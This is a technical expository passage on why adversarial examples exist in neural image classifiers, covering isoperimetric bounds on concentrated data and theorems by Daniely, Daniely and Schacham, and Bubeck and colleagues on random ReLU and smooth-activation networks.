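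The extension follows because a draw from the posterior, averaged over the labels the random target could have produced, has the same distribution as a draw from the prior. The trained classifier's boundary distances therefore have the same distribution as an untrained network's, for any number and choice of training inputs.

The assumption about the target is very strong. A target drawn from the prior has its own decision boundary, which lies at a relative distance of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from a typical image (the upper bound needs a separate proof for Gaussian processes). On such a task, the correct label would change under perturbations too small for anyone to see. The labels people give to photographs don't change under such perturbations, and adversarial examples were surprising because networks' labels do.

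The guarantee also holds only on average over the tasks that the prior could generate, not for one particular set of labels. The paper conjectures that a version for networks trained by gradient descent would also need labels that look typical of the random network at initialisation.

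## High-dimensional geometry and rotational symmetry: an upper bound without gradients

Showing that the boundary is as close as the lower bound allows requires a matching upper bound on the distance. For this, De Palma and colleagues refer to four papers from 2018 about the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Those papers consider an arbitrary classifier and a random input, whereas a random network is a random classifier with an arbitrary input. For fully connected networks, a symmetry of the random weights makes the two cases equivalent.

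### Isoperimetry on the sphere

If a point is drawn uniformly from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, its component in any fixed direction is very nearly a standard Gaussian variable when $d$ is large. Almost the whole sphere therefore lies within two or three units of the equator, even though the poles are $\sqrt{d}$ units away from it.

Suppose one class covers 1% of the sphere and is a cap around the north pole. A standard Gaussian exceeds 2.33 with probability 1% and −2.33 with probability 99%, so the cap consists of all points higher than 2.33, and 99% of all points are higher than −2.33. Getting from height −2.33 to 2.33 takes a step of 4.65, so about 99% of all points lie within Euclidean distance 4.7 of the class, whatever $d$ is. The radius of the sphere grows with $d$, so the relative distance falls from 17% at $d$ = 784 to 8.4% at $d$ = 3,072 and 1.2% at $d$ = 150,528.

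The cap is the worst case because, by Paul Lévy's isoperimetric inequality, no other set covering the same share of the sphere has fewer points within a given distance of it. A class made of stripes or scattered specks is therefore at least as close to the rest of the sphere. For Gaussian data, the worst case is a half-space, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

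A hyperplane through the centre divides the sphere into two half-spheres, which are caps. No other division into two equal classes keeps points farther from the boundary, so the linear classifier's median distance of 0.67 is the largest possible for any such division of this sphere. Linear classifiers are fragile in high dimension, and on evenly spread data any other classifier with two equal classes is at least as fragile.

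### Any classifier, on concentrated data

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) applied the inequality to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The task was to tell apart two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, mostly in 500 dimensions. If a classifier misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about $z/\sqrt{d}$, where $z$ is the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability $\mu$. The bound doesn't depend on the model. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and doubling that distance requires cutting the error rate to about one in 600,000.

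One of the ReLU networks trained by Gilmer and colleagues made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack restricted to the spheres still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks with three different architectures, and in all of them the average distance was close to the largest possible for the measured error rate. But a network with quadratic activation, given an unlimited supply of fresh training points, learned to separate the spheres perfectly, so it had no adversarial examples on them.

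*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated space, where nearly all the probability lies close to every set that holds at least half of it. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest probability that can remain farther than $b$ from such a set. If a classifier's error rate is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of all inputs lie within $b_1$ of an error.

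The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of all inputs are farther than $b_1$ from every error. By concentration, all but a share $\alpha(b_1)$ of the space lies within $b_1$ of these inputs. The errors take up more than that share, so at least one error lies within $b_1$ of one of these inputs, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within $b_1$ of an error, and a further step of $b_2$ reaches all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ of the space. On the sphere, $\alpha(2.33)$ is 1%, and the two steps add up to the 4.65 in the example.

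The theorem also covers Gaussian data, the cube and every distribution with independent coordinates, if distance in the last case is the number of coordinates changed. In that case, if a classifier has a 1% error rate, changing at most about $3\sqrt{d}$ coordinates can turn 99% of all inputs into errors. For $d = 3{,}072$, that is 168 coordinates. These proofs show only that the errors exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) uses concentration to derive attacks that run in polynomial time.

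A classifier need not make any errors for isoperimetry to apply. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied it to the regions that a classifier assigns to each label. If one label covers at most half of the space, the others cover at least half, and nearly every point is close to them. Since images are not spread evenly, the theorem includes a factor $U$, the highest density of a class compared with a uniform distribution. For pixels between 0 and 1, a random image from the class is either misclassified or within $\ell_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of a different label, with probability at least

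$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$, a distance of 0.5 is enough for 93% of images at any $d$. But $U$ can be much larger. If the images of a class used only half the range of every pixel, $U$ would be $2^d$. At $d$ = 3,072, the bound would then guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached 18.4, more than half the length of a random image in the cube.

The formula gives no better bound for $\ell_\infty$ than for $\ell_2$, because a classifier may read only one pixel. Changing the other pixels then doesn't help an attacker, so the $\ell_\infty$ distance equals the $\ell_2$ distance. Geometry alone therefore doesn't imply the $1/\sqrt{d}$ law in $\ell_\infty$. Random networks follow it because their gradients are spread over all coordinates.

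Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, dealt with unevenly spread images differently. They assumed that a generator turns a latent vector of $k$ independent standard Gaussian variables into an image, and that moving the latent vector moves the image by at most $L$ times as far. Isoperimetry then applies to the latent vectors. If no class has more than half the probability, at least 83% of latent vectors are within distance 2 of one with a different label, so the corresponding images are within $2L$ of an image with a different label.

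With images scaled to a typical length of $\sqrt{k}$, this is a relative distance of $2L/\sqrt{k}$. The relevant dimension is therefore the number of latent variables, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. With $k = 100$ and $L = 1$, the relative distance is 20%, which is large enough to notice.

Fawzi and colleagues show that the bound is exact when the boundary is a hyperplane in the latent space and the limit on the generator is tight. Latent vectors typically lie much closer to the boundary when labels alternate between the unit cells of a checkerboard. For $k = 100$, at least 99% lie within 0.05 of this boundary, compared with only 4% for a hyperplane through the centre.

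### A random network in place of random data

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) assumes that the network is random, instead of the data. Its first theorem covers odd activations ($\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$), such as tanh. The argument for a fully connected network without biases has three steps.

1. *A fixed input behaves like a random one.* The first layer multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W$. If its entries are independent Gaussians with the same variance, then $WU$ has the same distribution as $W$ for every rotation $U$. Rotating the input before it enters the network therefore leaves the distribution of the network's output function unchanged. Rotations also preserve distances. The boundary distance of a fixed input $x$ thus has the same distribution as that of a random point on its orbit, the set of all points that rotations can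 turn $x$ into. Here the orbit is the whole sphere of radius $\|x\|_2$.

2. *Both classes cover half of the orbit.* With odd activations in every layer, $f(-x) = -f(x)$, so the region with positive output is a mirror image of the region with negative output. (Daniely assumes that $d$ is even, which makes the reflection $x \mapsto -x$ a rotation.)

3. *Isoperimetry does the rest.* Nearly all points on the orbit are close to the positive region, and nearly all are close to the negative region. Most points are therefore close to both, so they have a point with the opposite label nearby whichever label they have themselves.

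The result is that, with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$ over the weights, either the output at $x$ is exactly zero or the label changes within relative distance

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d-2}}.$$

The proof does not require the network to be smooth or nearly linear. There can be any number of later layers, with any widths and weights, as long as their activations are odd and the first layer is independent of the later ones. The lower bound of De Palma and colleagues, by contrast, requires every hidden layer to be infinitely wide. However, Daniely's argument gives no algorithm for finding the perturbation.

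For a probability of 90%, $\tau$ has to be about 9.8. At $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$, the theorem then guarantees a label change within a distance of about 10, or 18% of the input's length at $d$ = 3,072. This is about six times the distance for the linear classifier, whose boundary is within 1.64 of the input with the same probability. An odd network outputs zero at the origin, so its label is certain to change within about one input length, and the 90% guarantee improves on this only when $d$ is at least 98.

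The excess comes from the inequality in the third step. Daniely uses a general concentration inequality for the group of rotations, which also covers convolutional networks. For fully connected networks, Lévy's inequality on the sphere applies directly and reduces the 90% distance to 1.64, apart from a correction that vanishes as $d$ grows. The same comparison works at every other probability. A random network with odd activations is therefore no more robust in $\ell_2$ than a random linear classifier, whatever its width and depth.

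### What the ReLU theorem adds

A ReLU network is not an odd function, so its two classes need not be equally large. It could in principle give almost the whole sphere the same label, and then isoperimetry would give little information about where the other label is. Daniely's second theorem rules this out for networks of constant depth with independent Gaussian weights in every layer. With probability approaching one as $d$ grows, each label covers at least a fraction $1/\ln d$ of the orbit.

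To prove this, he draws about $\sqrt{\ln d}$ random points from the orbit. In high dimension these points are far from parallel, and the hidden layers keep their feature vectors a fixed distance apart. The output layer then gives each point a Gaussian output, and these outputs differ enough that the largest is almost certainly positive and the smallest almost certainly negative. If either label covered less than $1/\ln d$ of the orbit, such a small sample would usually miss it.

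The smaller share weakens the bound from the isoperimetric step, so the guaranteed relative distance is of order $\ln d/\sqrt{d}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{d}$. The hidden layers must also have many more neurons than $\ln d$, which is a mild requirement.

The extra logarithm looks like an artefact of the proof. In an infinitely wide network with one hidden ReLU layer, the outputs at two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of $\Psi(0) = 1/\pi$. The outputs therefore share a component across nearly the whole sphere, which makes one label more common. For large $d$, the smaller class covers more than 32% of the sphere in half of all such networks, and this share does not shrink as $d$ grows. The share does shrink with depth, because each ReLU layer raises the correlation. With three hidden layers the corresponding share is about 20%, and very deep networks give nearly every input on the sphere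 the same label. The theorem for odd activations needs no limit on depth because the mirror symmetry holds for any number of layers.

### Convolutional networks and the number of channels

A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every patch of an image, so it has less rotational symmetry than a fully connected layer. An arbitrary rotation of all $d$ coordinates would mix distant pixels and change the distribution of the output. The remaining symmetry is under rotations of the channels, which turn every pixel's colour vector in the same way.

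Let $c$ be the number of channels and $n$ the number of pixels, so that $d = cn$, and write the image as a $c \times n$ matrix $X$ with one column per pixel. For odd activations, Daniely's theorem guarantees a label change within relative distance

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{c-2}}\cdot\frac{\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}}{\|X\|},$$

again with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\tau^2/32}$. The spectral norm $\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and $\|X\|$ is the image's ordinary Euclidean length. The spectral norm enters because two rotations $U$ and $V$ of the channels produce images that differ by $(U-V)X$, whose length is at most $\|U-V\|\,\|X\|_{\mathrm{sp}}$.

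The ratio of the two norms is 1 if all pixels are multiples of a single colour, and it can fall to $1/\sqrt{\min(c,n)}$ if the pixels vary as much as possible. A fully connected network has $n = 1$ and $c = d$, so the ratio is 1. For a typical random input with at least as many channels as pixels, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt{cn} = 1/\sqrt{d}$, which is the optimal rate. With fewer channels than pixels, the bound is only of order $1/c$, regardless of the image size.

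An ordinary colour image has three channels, an odd number, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but its formula would be useless here anyway. The first factor is $\tau$ and the second is between 0.58 and 1, so at 90% probability the guaranteed distance is between 5.7 and 9.8 times the length of the image. A network that is an odd function already outputs zero for an all-zero image, which is only one image length away. Better constants wouldn't help much, because the orbit contains only recoloured versions of the same picture and three-dimensional rotations show no useful concentration. The ReLU version has the same problem, since it assumes that the number of channels grows faster than $\ln d$.

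For convolutional networks on ordinary images, neither the four papers from 2018 nor Daniely's theorem gives an upper bound that matches the lower bound of De Palma and colleagues. A sharper result for convolutional networks followed in 2026.

### Are natural images concentrated?

The theorems that hold for any classifier also apply to people. If natural images were spread out in the way that Shafahi and colleagues or Fawzi and colleagues require, people would either mislabel many images or change their answers after tiny perturbations. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argue that if human vision is robust, natural images can't come from a smooth generator with a very large number of latent variables. The versions based on error sets also allow a classifier to be robust if it makes no errors, because it then has no error set to expand.

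Shafahi and colleagues prove that enlarging every MNIST pixel into a block of identical pixels leaves the best achievable relative distance unchanged, so adding pixels does not by itself make images more concentrated. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the dimension. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that real images are not uniform on a sphere, and it answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether concentration explains practical adversarial examples.

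Gilmer and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with a set of hypothetical errors. They used a hyperplane to cut off the most extreme 1% of images along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a test image to this set was 6.59. A theorem that uses only the error rate therefore cannot guarantee a smaller average distance for a classifier with a 1% error rate.

An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical digit, treated as a vector, has a length of about 9.4. If the digits were spread evenly over a sphere of that radius, no classifier with a 0.7% error rate could have an average distance above roughly 0.8. The measured distance may be too long because it comes from an attack, which can miss closer errors, but it suggests that ordinary training already exceeds the sphere's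 limit. A network that Madry and colleagues trained on attacked images reached an estimated 5.0 with an error rate of 1.4%, so at least on MNIST, most of the ordinary network's fragility is avoidable.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with trained networks on images from a generator with 100 latent variables. Under the bound, a quarter of the images from a generator trained on CIFAR-10 lie within a relative distance of 10% from the boundary. The corresponding distance was 0.02% for a standard network and 0.2% for a network trained on attacked images, which makes them 500 and 50 times more fragile than the bound requires.

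The size of this gap depends on which perturbations are allowed. If the altered image must also come from the generator, the standard network's distance rises from 0.02% to 0.59%. In latent space, where the generator's smoothness has no effect, its distance is about a fifth of the bound. Isoperimetry therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how far apart the classes lie among generated images, but it doesn't account for the much smaller perturbations that standard attacks find, which leave the generator's range.

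The network-based theorems of Daniely and of De Palma and colleagues hold for any fixed input, whether it is a photograph, a digit or noise, so the objection about how natural images are distributed doesn't apply to them. Robust human vision is not a counterexample, because human vision is not a network with random weights. But the input must be chosen independently of the weights, and Daniely's proof also requires that the first layer have no preferred direction. Training on images breaks both conditions, whereas the theorems about any classifier would still hold for a trained network if the data were concentrated enough.

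## ReLU networks with shrinking layers: gradient flow reaches the boundary

Isoperimetry shows that a nearby point with the other label exists, but not how to find it. Five years before Daniely's theorem, Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave a method for one family of ReLU networks. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, they proved that following the gradient of the output leads to the decision boundary within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

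### The theorem

The network has $t$ weight matrices and no biases:

$$f(x) = W_t\,\sigma(W_{t-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1 x)\cdots).$$

The input dimension is $d_1 = d$, the hidden layers have widths $d_2,\dots,d_t$, and $W_t$ has a single row. The weights are independent Gaussians with the usual variance of one over the fan-in.

Gradient flow starts at $x$ and moves continuously against the gradient if the output is positive, or along it if the output is negative. The path is at least as long as the straight-line distance between its ends, so a short path to the boundary proves that the boundary is close to $x$.

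The theorem keeps the number of layers fixed while $d$ grows. Each layer's width must become a vanishing fraction of the width before it, and the last hidden layer must still grow faster than $\ln d$. Hidden layers of $d^{0.8}$ and $d^{0.6}$ neurons qualify, for example, which at $d$ = 3,072 means 616 and 124 neurons. Then for any fixed nonzero input $x$, with probability approaching one over the weights, gradient flow of length

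$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

changes the sign of the output. The tilde hides a factor of $\sqrt{\ln d}$. (The published statement asks only that the last hidden layer's width go to infinity, but its proof uses the faster growth.) Gradient descent with small enough steps stays close to the same path and also succeeds.

A corollary extends this to any distribution of inputs, showing that for most random networks, gradient flow succeeds on most inputs. If gradient flow fails on each fixed input for at most 1% of networks, then the fraction of inputs on which it fails, averaged over networks, is at most 1%. By Markov's inequality, at most one network in ten can then fail on 10% of inputs or more. Daniely and Schacham are most interested in distributions on which some other classifier, such as a person, is robust.

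The result can't be extended from most inputs to all inputs, because an input chosen after seeing the weights may lie far from the boundary. In the linear classifier, for example, the distance from an input parallel to $w$ to the boundary equals the input's norm.

### Surjectivity after deleting columns

The proof requires a lower bound on the gradient that holds along the whole path, and this bound comes from a property of random matrices. A matrix $W$ with $k$ rows and $d$ columns maps the unit ball in $d$ dimensions to an ellipsoid in $k$ dimensions. Daniely and Schacham call $W$ $c$-surjective if the ellipsoid contains a ball of radius $c$ around the origin. Equivalently, $\|y^\top W\|_2 \ge c$ for every unit vector $y$. The second form is more useful here because computing a gradient means multiplying a row vector by one weight matrix after another, and multiplying by a $c$-surjective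 matrix gives a vector at least $c$ times as long as the original.

For a random matrix much wider than tall, $c$ is close to $1-\sqrt{k/d}$, so a matrix that maps 3,072 inputs to 616 neurons has $c \approx 0.55$.

The proof needs this to survive the deletion of columns, because deletion is what a ReLU does. When a neuron's input is negative, its output is zero and small changes to its input have no effect. The weights that carry its output to the next layer form one column of the next matrix, and setting that column to zero changes neither the network's output near $x$ nor its gradient. The gradient at $x$ is therefore the plain matrix product

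$$W_t^x\,W_{t-1}^x\cdots W_1^x,$$

where $W_j^x$ is $W_j$ without the columns of inactive neurons. ($W_1$ keeps all its columns, since they belong to input coordinates.)

The set of inactive neurons changes along the path, so Daniely and Schacham require a matrix that remains $c_2$-surjective when restricted to any subset containing at least a fraction $c_1$ of its columns. They prove in three steps that a random matrix has this property.

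1. *One direction.* For a fixed unit vector $y$, the entries of $y^\top W$ are $d$ independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$. The most damaging deletion removes the largest entries. Even if only the smallest fifth remain, their squares add up to about 0.0042, so the vector still has a length of about 0.065. This number doesn't depend on $d$, and the probability of falling far below it is exponentially small in $d$.

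2. *Many directions.* A finite set of about $2^{O(k)}$ directions comes close to every unit vector in $k$ dimensions. If $k$ is a small enough fraction of $d$, the exponentially small failure probability outweighs the number of directions, so the bound holds for all of them at once. This is where the proof uses the shrinking width.

3. *All directions.* Suppose that the ellipsoid missed some point very near the origin. Because it is convex, a hyperplane would separate it from that point, and it would hardly extend at all in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane. But one of the directions in the finite set is almost the same, and there the ellipsoid does extend. The contradiction costs a factor of two in the constant.

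### Following the gradient to the boundary

At the starting point, about half of the neurons in each layer are active, and a fixed fraction of them have inputs well above zero. A neuron whose input is at least $b$ switches off only if that input falls by at least $b$, so if the vector of inputs to a layer's neurons moves by a Euclidean distance $R$, at most $(R/b)^2$ such neurons can switch off.

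In a first hidden layer of 616 neurons, for instance, about 190 have inputs above 0.5. A movement of length 3 in the layer's inputs can switch off at most 36 of them, which leaves 154, a quarter of the layer. In the proof, the random weight matrices have bounded spectral norms, so a path of length proportional to $\sqrt{\ln d}$ moves every layer's inputs by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\ln d}$. The path can then switch off at most a multiple of $\ln d$ of these neurons, a vanishing share of any layer much wider than $\ln d$. Enough columns remain in every layer to keep the gradient's norm above a constant $c$ along the whole path.

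A reviewer of the paper asked how a lower bound on the gradient controls the change in output, since Lipschitz arguments usually use an upper bound (NeurIPS published reviews, 2020). Gradient flow always moves in the steepest direction, so by the chain rule the output changes by exactly $\|\nabla f\|_2$ per unit of length. If the gradient norm is at least $c$ along a path of length $s$, the output therefore changes by at least $cs$.

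Now take $\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{d}$. The output is at most $\sqrt{\ln d}$ with probability approaching one, so the flow reaches the boundary after a length of at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln d}}{c}.$$

At $d$ = 3,072, $\sqrt{\ln d}$ is 2.83. With $c = 0.5$, chosen here for illustration, the path is at most 5.7 long, or 10% of the input's length (55.4). At $d$ = 150,528, the same $c$ gives at most 6.9, or 1.8% of the input's length (388). The logarithm is only a safety margin, because the typical output is of order one and a standard Gaussian exceeds 2.83 in absolute value less than once in 200 draws.

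For a ReLU network, a lower bound on the gradient does not quite guarantee that the flow reaches the boundary, because the gradient can jump. For example, the function $1+|s|$ has a slope of size one everywhere except at $s = 0$, but the flow stops there, so the function never reaches zero. The published proof omits such points, but surjectivity largely resolves this problem. Where a single neuron is exactly at its threshold, any average of the gradients on the two sides corresponds to shrinking one column instead of deleting it, and the remaining columns keep the size of the average above $c$ too. Several neurons at their thresholds in different layers at once would need a longer argument.

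### The cost of depth

Each weight matrix multiplies the gradient bound by $c_2$, so $c = c_2^{\,t}$, and the path-length bound grows exponentially with depth. One NeurIPS reviewer listed this as a weakness, and the NeurIPS meta-review (2020) warned that the asymptotic notation could hide constants large enough to limit the theorem's relevance.

The constants are indeed large. The proof allows for only a fifth of the columns to remain, in which case $c_2$ can't be more than about 0.065. For one hidden layer at $d$ = 3,072, the guaranteed path length is then about 670, twelve times the length of the image. Like an odd network, a ReLU network without biases has its boundary within one image length anyway. The guarantee improves on that only when $d$ exceeds about 750,000, and with two hidden layers only beyond about 250 million. (Using the fact that $W_1$ never loses columns would recover most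 of one factor of $c_2$.)

Most of this loss comes from the proof, which allows for the worst possible choice of deleted columns. At $x$ itself, the earlier layers determine which neurons are inactive, independently of the next matrix. Losing half the columns this way shrinks the gradient only by a factor of about 0.71 per hidden layer. The typical output shrinks by the same factor, but the proof still uses $\sqrt{\ln d}$.

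These two effects cancel, as they do in a wide two-layer network, and a lemma in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) shows that depth and width don't matter. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x)\cdot x$, and with random weights the gradient's direction is uniform on the sphere. The ratio $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ therefore has a median of 0.67 in high dimension, the same as for a linear classifier. As before, this ratio is the true distance only if the gradient barely changes on the way to the boundary. Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient's norm stays large, but its direction could still change, and the flow could follow a curve.

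### Few large changes instead of many small ones

Daniely and Schacham were inspired by *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019). Shamir and colleagues argue that in a ReLU network with $m$ classes, changing about $m$ input coordinates is enough to reach any other class, whatever the network's depth and width. They count how many coordinates change and don't limit the size of each change.

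Their simplest example has 20 random hyperplanes, which cut the input space into about a million cells. To get from one cell to another, they look for two coordinates that, moved in the right proportion, push the input toward the target cell's side of all 20 hyperplanes. Moving far enough in that direction reaches the target cell from any starting point. A heuristic count and experiments suggest that such a pair usually exists once the input dimension $d$ is somewhat above 250.

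For a neural network, the algorithm picks an image that already has the target label and records the outputs along the straight line from $x$ to that image. It then changes only $m$ coordinates of $x$ so that the output follows the recorded path, which requires inverting an $m \times m$ matrix on each linear piece of the network. One extra coordinate keeps the algorithm from getting stuck at the borders between pieces. The number of changed coordinates stays at $m+1$ however many steps the algorithm takes. The argument doesn't carry over to $\ell_2$, because many small steps can add up to a large Euclidean distance.

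On MNIST, which has ten classes, changing the same 11 pixels by different amounts made a trained network with 256 hidden neurons classify a 7 as any other digit. The algorithm found no solution with 10 pixels. Shamir and colleagues leave open whether the algorithm always succeeds, since it could in principle take ever smaller steps and stall.

Daniely and Schacham object that the changes may be too large to give a valid input. Suppose the coordinates of $x$ lie between −1 and 1, and a linear classifier with weights of size at most $1/\sqrt{d}$ outputs 1. Changing $K$ coordinates by at most $M$ each moves the output by at most $KM/\sqrt{d}$, so bringing the output to 0 requires $M$ to be at least $\sqrt{d}/K$. For $K = 11$, this minimum is 2.5 at MNIST's dimension, 5 at $d$ = 3,072 and 35 at $d$ = 150,528, but a coordinate can change by at most 2 without leaving the valid range.

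If the range is enforced, the number of changed coordinates has to grow with dimension. For example, the sign-flipping attacker of De Palma and colleagues needs about eight flips at $d$ = 3,072 and about 45 at $d$ = 150,528.

Shamir and colleagues asked whether some other argument could handle $\ell_2$ distance, and a NeurIPS reviewer credited Daniely and Schacham with answering this for random networks with shrinking layers. The argument about few coordinates is less rigorous, but it also applies to trained networks because it requires little more than invertible $m \times m$ matrices.

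### Why the layers have to shrink

The theorem assumes that each layer is narrower than the one before it, which excludes most networks of practical interest, since their hidden layers are often as wide as the preceding layers or wider. Bubeck and colleagues call the two-layer case "undercomplete" because the network has far fewer neurons than input coordinates.

The assumption is somewhat stronger than the proof requires, because surjectivity only needs each layer to be narrower than the last by a large enough constant factor. *Random Matrices and Erasure Robust Frames* (Wang, 2014) shows that the smallest singular value of a random Gaussian matrix with $k$ rows stays above a positive constant no matter which columns are deleted, as long as at least $(1+\delta)k$ remain, for any fixed $\delta > 0$. So if a fifth of the neurons are sure to stay active, any fixed ratio above five between successive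 widths is enough. But this constant can be tiny. When the width drops tenfold and a fifth of the columns remain, Wang's formula guarantees only about 0.00002, compared with 0.68 for the full matrix.

This method doesn't work for layers of equal or growing width. A matrix with more rows than columns maps the unit ball into a lower-dimensional subspace of the output space, so the image contains no ball. With one very wide hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of many more vectors than there are dimensions, and switching off the right neurons could make the sum cancel. It doesn't cancel at $x$, where the gradient's length is about 0.71 for any large width. A proof for wide networks has to show that it doesn't cancel for the activation patterns near $x$ either, and the surjectivity argument doesn't account for how those patterns arise.

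Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the theorem holds without shrinking widths and that an analogous theorem holds for convolutional networks. Their small experiment on MNIST also suggested that the widths need not shrink. It used trained networks with 100 neurons in every hidden layer, and gradient descent still flipped most labels within a distance of a few units. Later papers relaxed the width condition for fully connected networks and then removed it, as Daniely and Mehalel (2026) recount in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

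## One gradient step in two-layer and deep networks of moderate width

In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues dropped the requirement that a two-layer network's hidden layer be much narrower than the input, and replaced the gradient path of Daniely and Schacham with a single step. For an input of norm $\sqrt{d}$, one step of order-one length along the gradient is enough to change the label in most random two-layer networks. Later that year, two of them and Peter Bartlett extended the result to deeper ReLU networks.

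### The two-layer theorems

The network is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x),$$

where the entries of $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$ and each $a_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Gaussian output weights would need only minor changes to the proof. The input is fixed before the weights are drawn, and $\gamma$ is the probability of failure.

The first theorem covers smooth activations, meaning that the slope of $\sigma$ is bounded and changes at a bounded rate. It requires

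$$m \ge C_1 \ln^3(1/\gamma) \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \ge C_2 \ln(m/\gamma)\,\ln(1/\gamma).$$

With probability at least $1-\gamma$, a single gradient step of length at most $C_3\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)}$ then changes the sign of the output. For a fixed $\gamma$, the width only has to exceed a constant, and it can grow almost exponentially with $d$.

For the ReLU, the preprint by Bubeck and colleagues required $m$ to be at least of order $d\ln^2 d$ and at most about $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Since Daniely and Schacham's theorem needs $m$ far below $d$, neither result covered widths close to $d$. The conference version closed this gap by lowering the minimum width to order $\ln^6 d$. (Leaving constants aside, $\ln^6 d$ is smaller than $d\ln^2 d$ only when $d$ is above about 5,500.)

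The ReLU theorem holds for any nonzero input, because scaling the input only scales the output. It also holds for networks with biases. A bias acts like an extra input coordinate with a constant value, so the attacker leaves that coordinate out of the step.

### Output, gradient and curvature

The three facts behind near-linearity each have a short derivation. The output's mean square is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X)^2]$, where $X$ is a standard Gaussian, because the random signs $a_i$ make every cross term in the squared sum average to zero. If the slope of $\sigma$ is at most one and $\sigma(0)=0$, Bernstein's inequality, which bounds sums of independent variables without heavy tails, then shows that $|f(x)|$ stays below about $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\gamma)}$.

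The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)\,w_i .$$

Each slope $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)$ depends on the vector $w_i$ that it multiplies, but only through the component of $w_i$ along $x$. This dependence complicates the calculation, so Bubeck and colleagues remove the gradient's component along $x$. Given the slopes, the rest of the gradient is exactly a Gaussian vector in $d-1$ dimensions, and its squared length is close to the average of $\sigma'(w_i\cdot x)^2$. The gradient's length is therefore of order one too.

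For a smooth activation, the curvature of $f$ in a unit direction $u$ is

$$u^\top\nabla^2 f(x)\,u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma''(w_i\cdot x)\,(w_i\cdot u)^2 .$$

For a fixed $u$, this is roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of order $1/d$. Taking the worst direction multiplies this by the factor of $\sqrt{d}$. A grid fine enough to represent every direction has about $e^{cd}$ points for some constant $c$, and the largest of that many Gaussian variables is about $\sqrt{2cd}$ standard deviations.

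### From a stable gradient to a change of sign

The lemma that turns a stable gradient into a sign flip comes from following the output along the step. A step meant to change the output by $\eta$ is $\delta = \eta\,\nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$. Let $h(t) = f(x+t\delta)$ be the output along the way. By the chain rule,

$$h'(t) = \eta + \big(\nabla f(x+t\delta)-\nabla f(x)\big)\cdot\delta .$$

The length of $\delta$ is $|\eta|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$, so the second term is at most $|\eta|$ times the relative change of the gradient. Integrating from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives the lemma's bound on the error.

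The theorems use a step long enough to cross the boundary for almost any draw of the weights, so the step usually goes well past it. Overshooting does not undo the crossing, because the network remains nearly linear at distances much greater than one.

The constants are again too large for actual images. In the proof for smooth activations, the step has length

$$\frac{32\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)}}{c^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2},$$

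where $c^2 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X)^2]$ is at most one if the slope is at most one. For a failure probability of 10%, the length is at least about 49. A linear classifier would need 1.64, and a 32 by 32 colour image has a length of only 55. Even with $c$ and the bound on the second derivative set to one, the proof's estimate of the gradient change becomes small enough only when $d$ exceeds a billion.

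### Three scales, and the limits on width

Bubeck and colleagues classify distances by comparing them with the input's length, $\sqrt{d}$. At the macroscopic scale, where the distance is comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, the network may behave in complicated ways, and the proof does not cover this scale. At the mesoscopic scale, where the distance is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}$, the gradient hardly changes. The boundary is at a distance of order one, well inside this range. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, at distances much smaller than one, where the jumps of the gradient matter.

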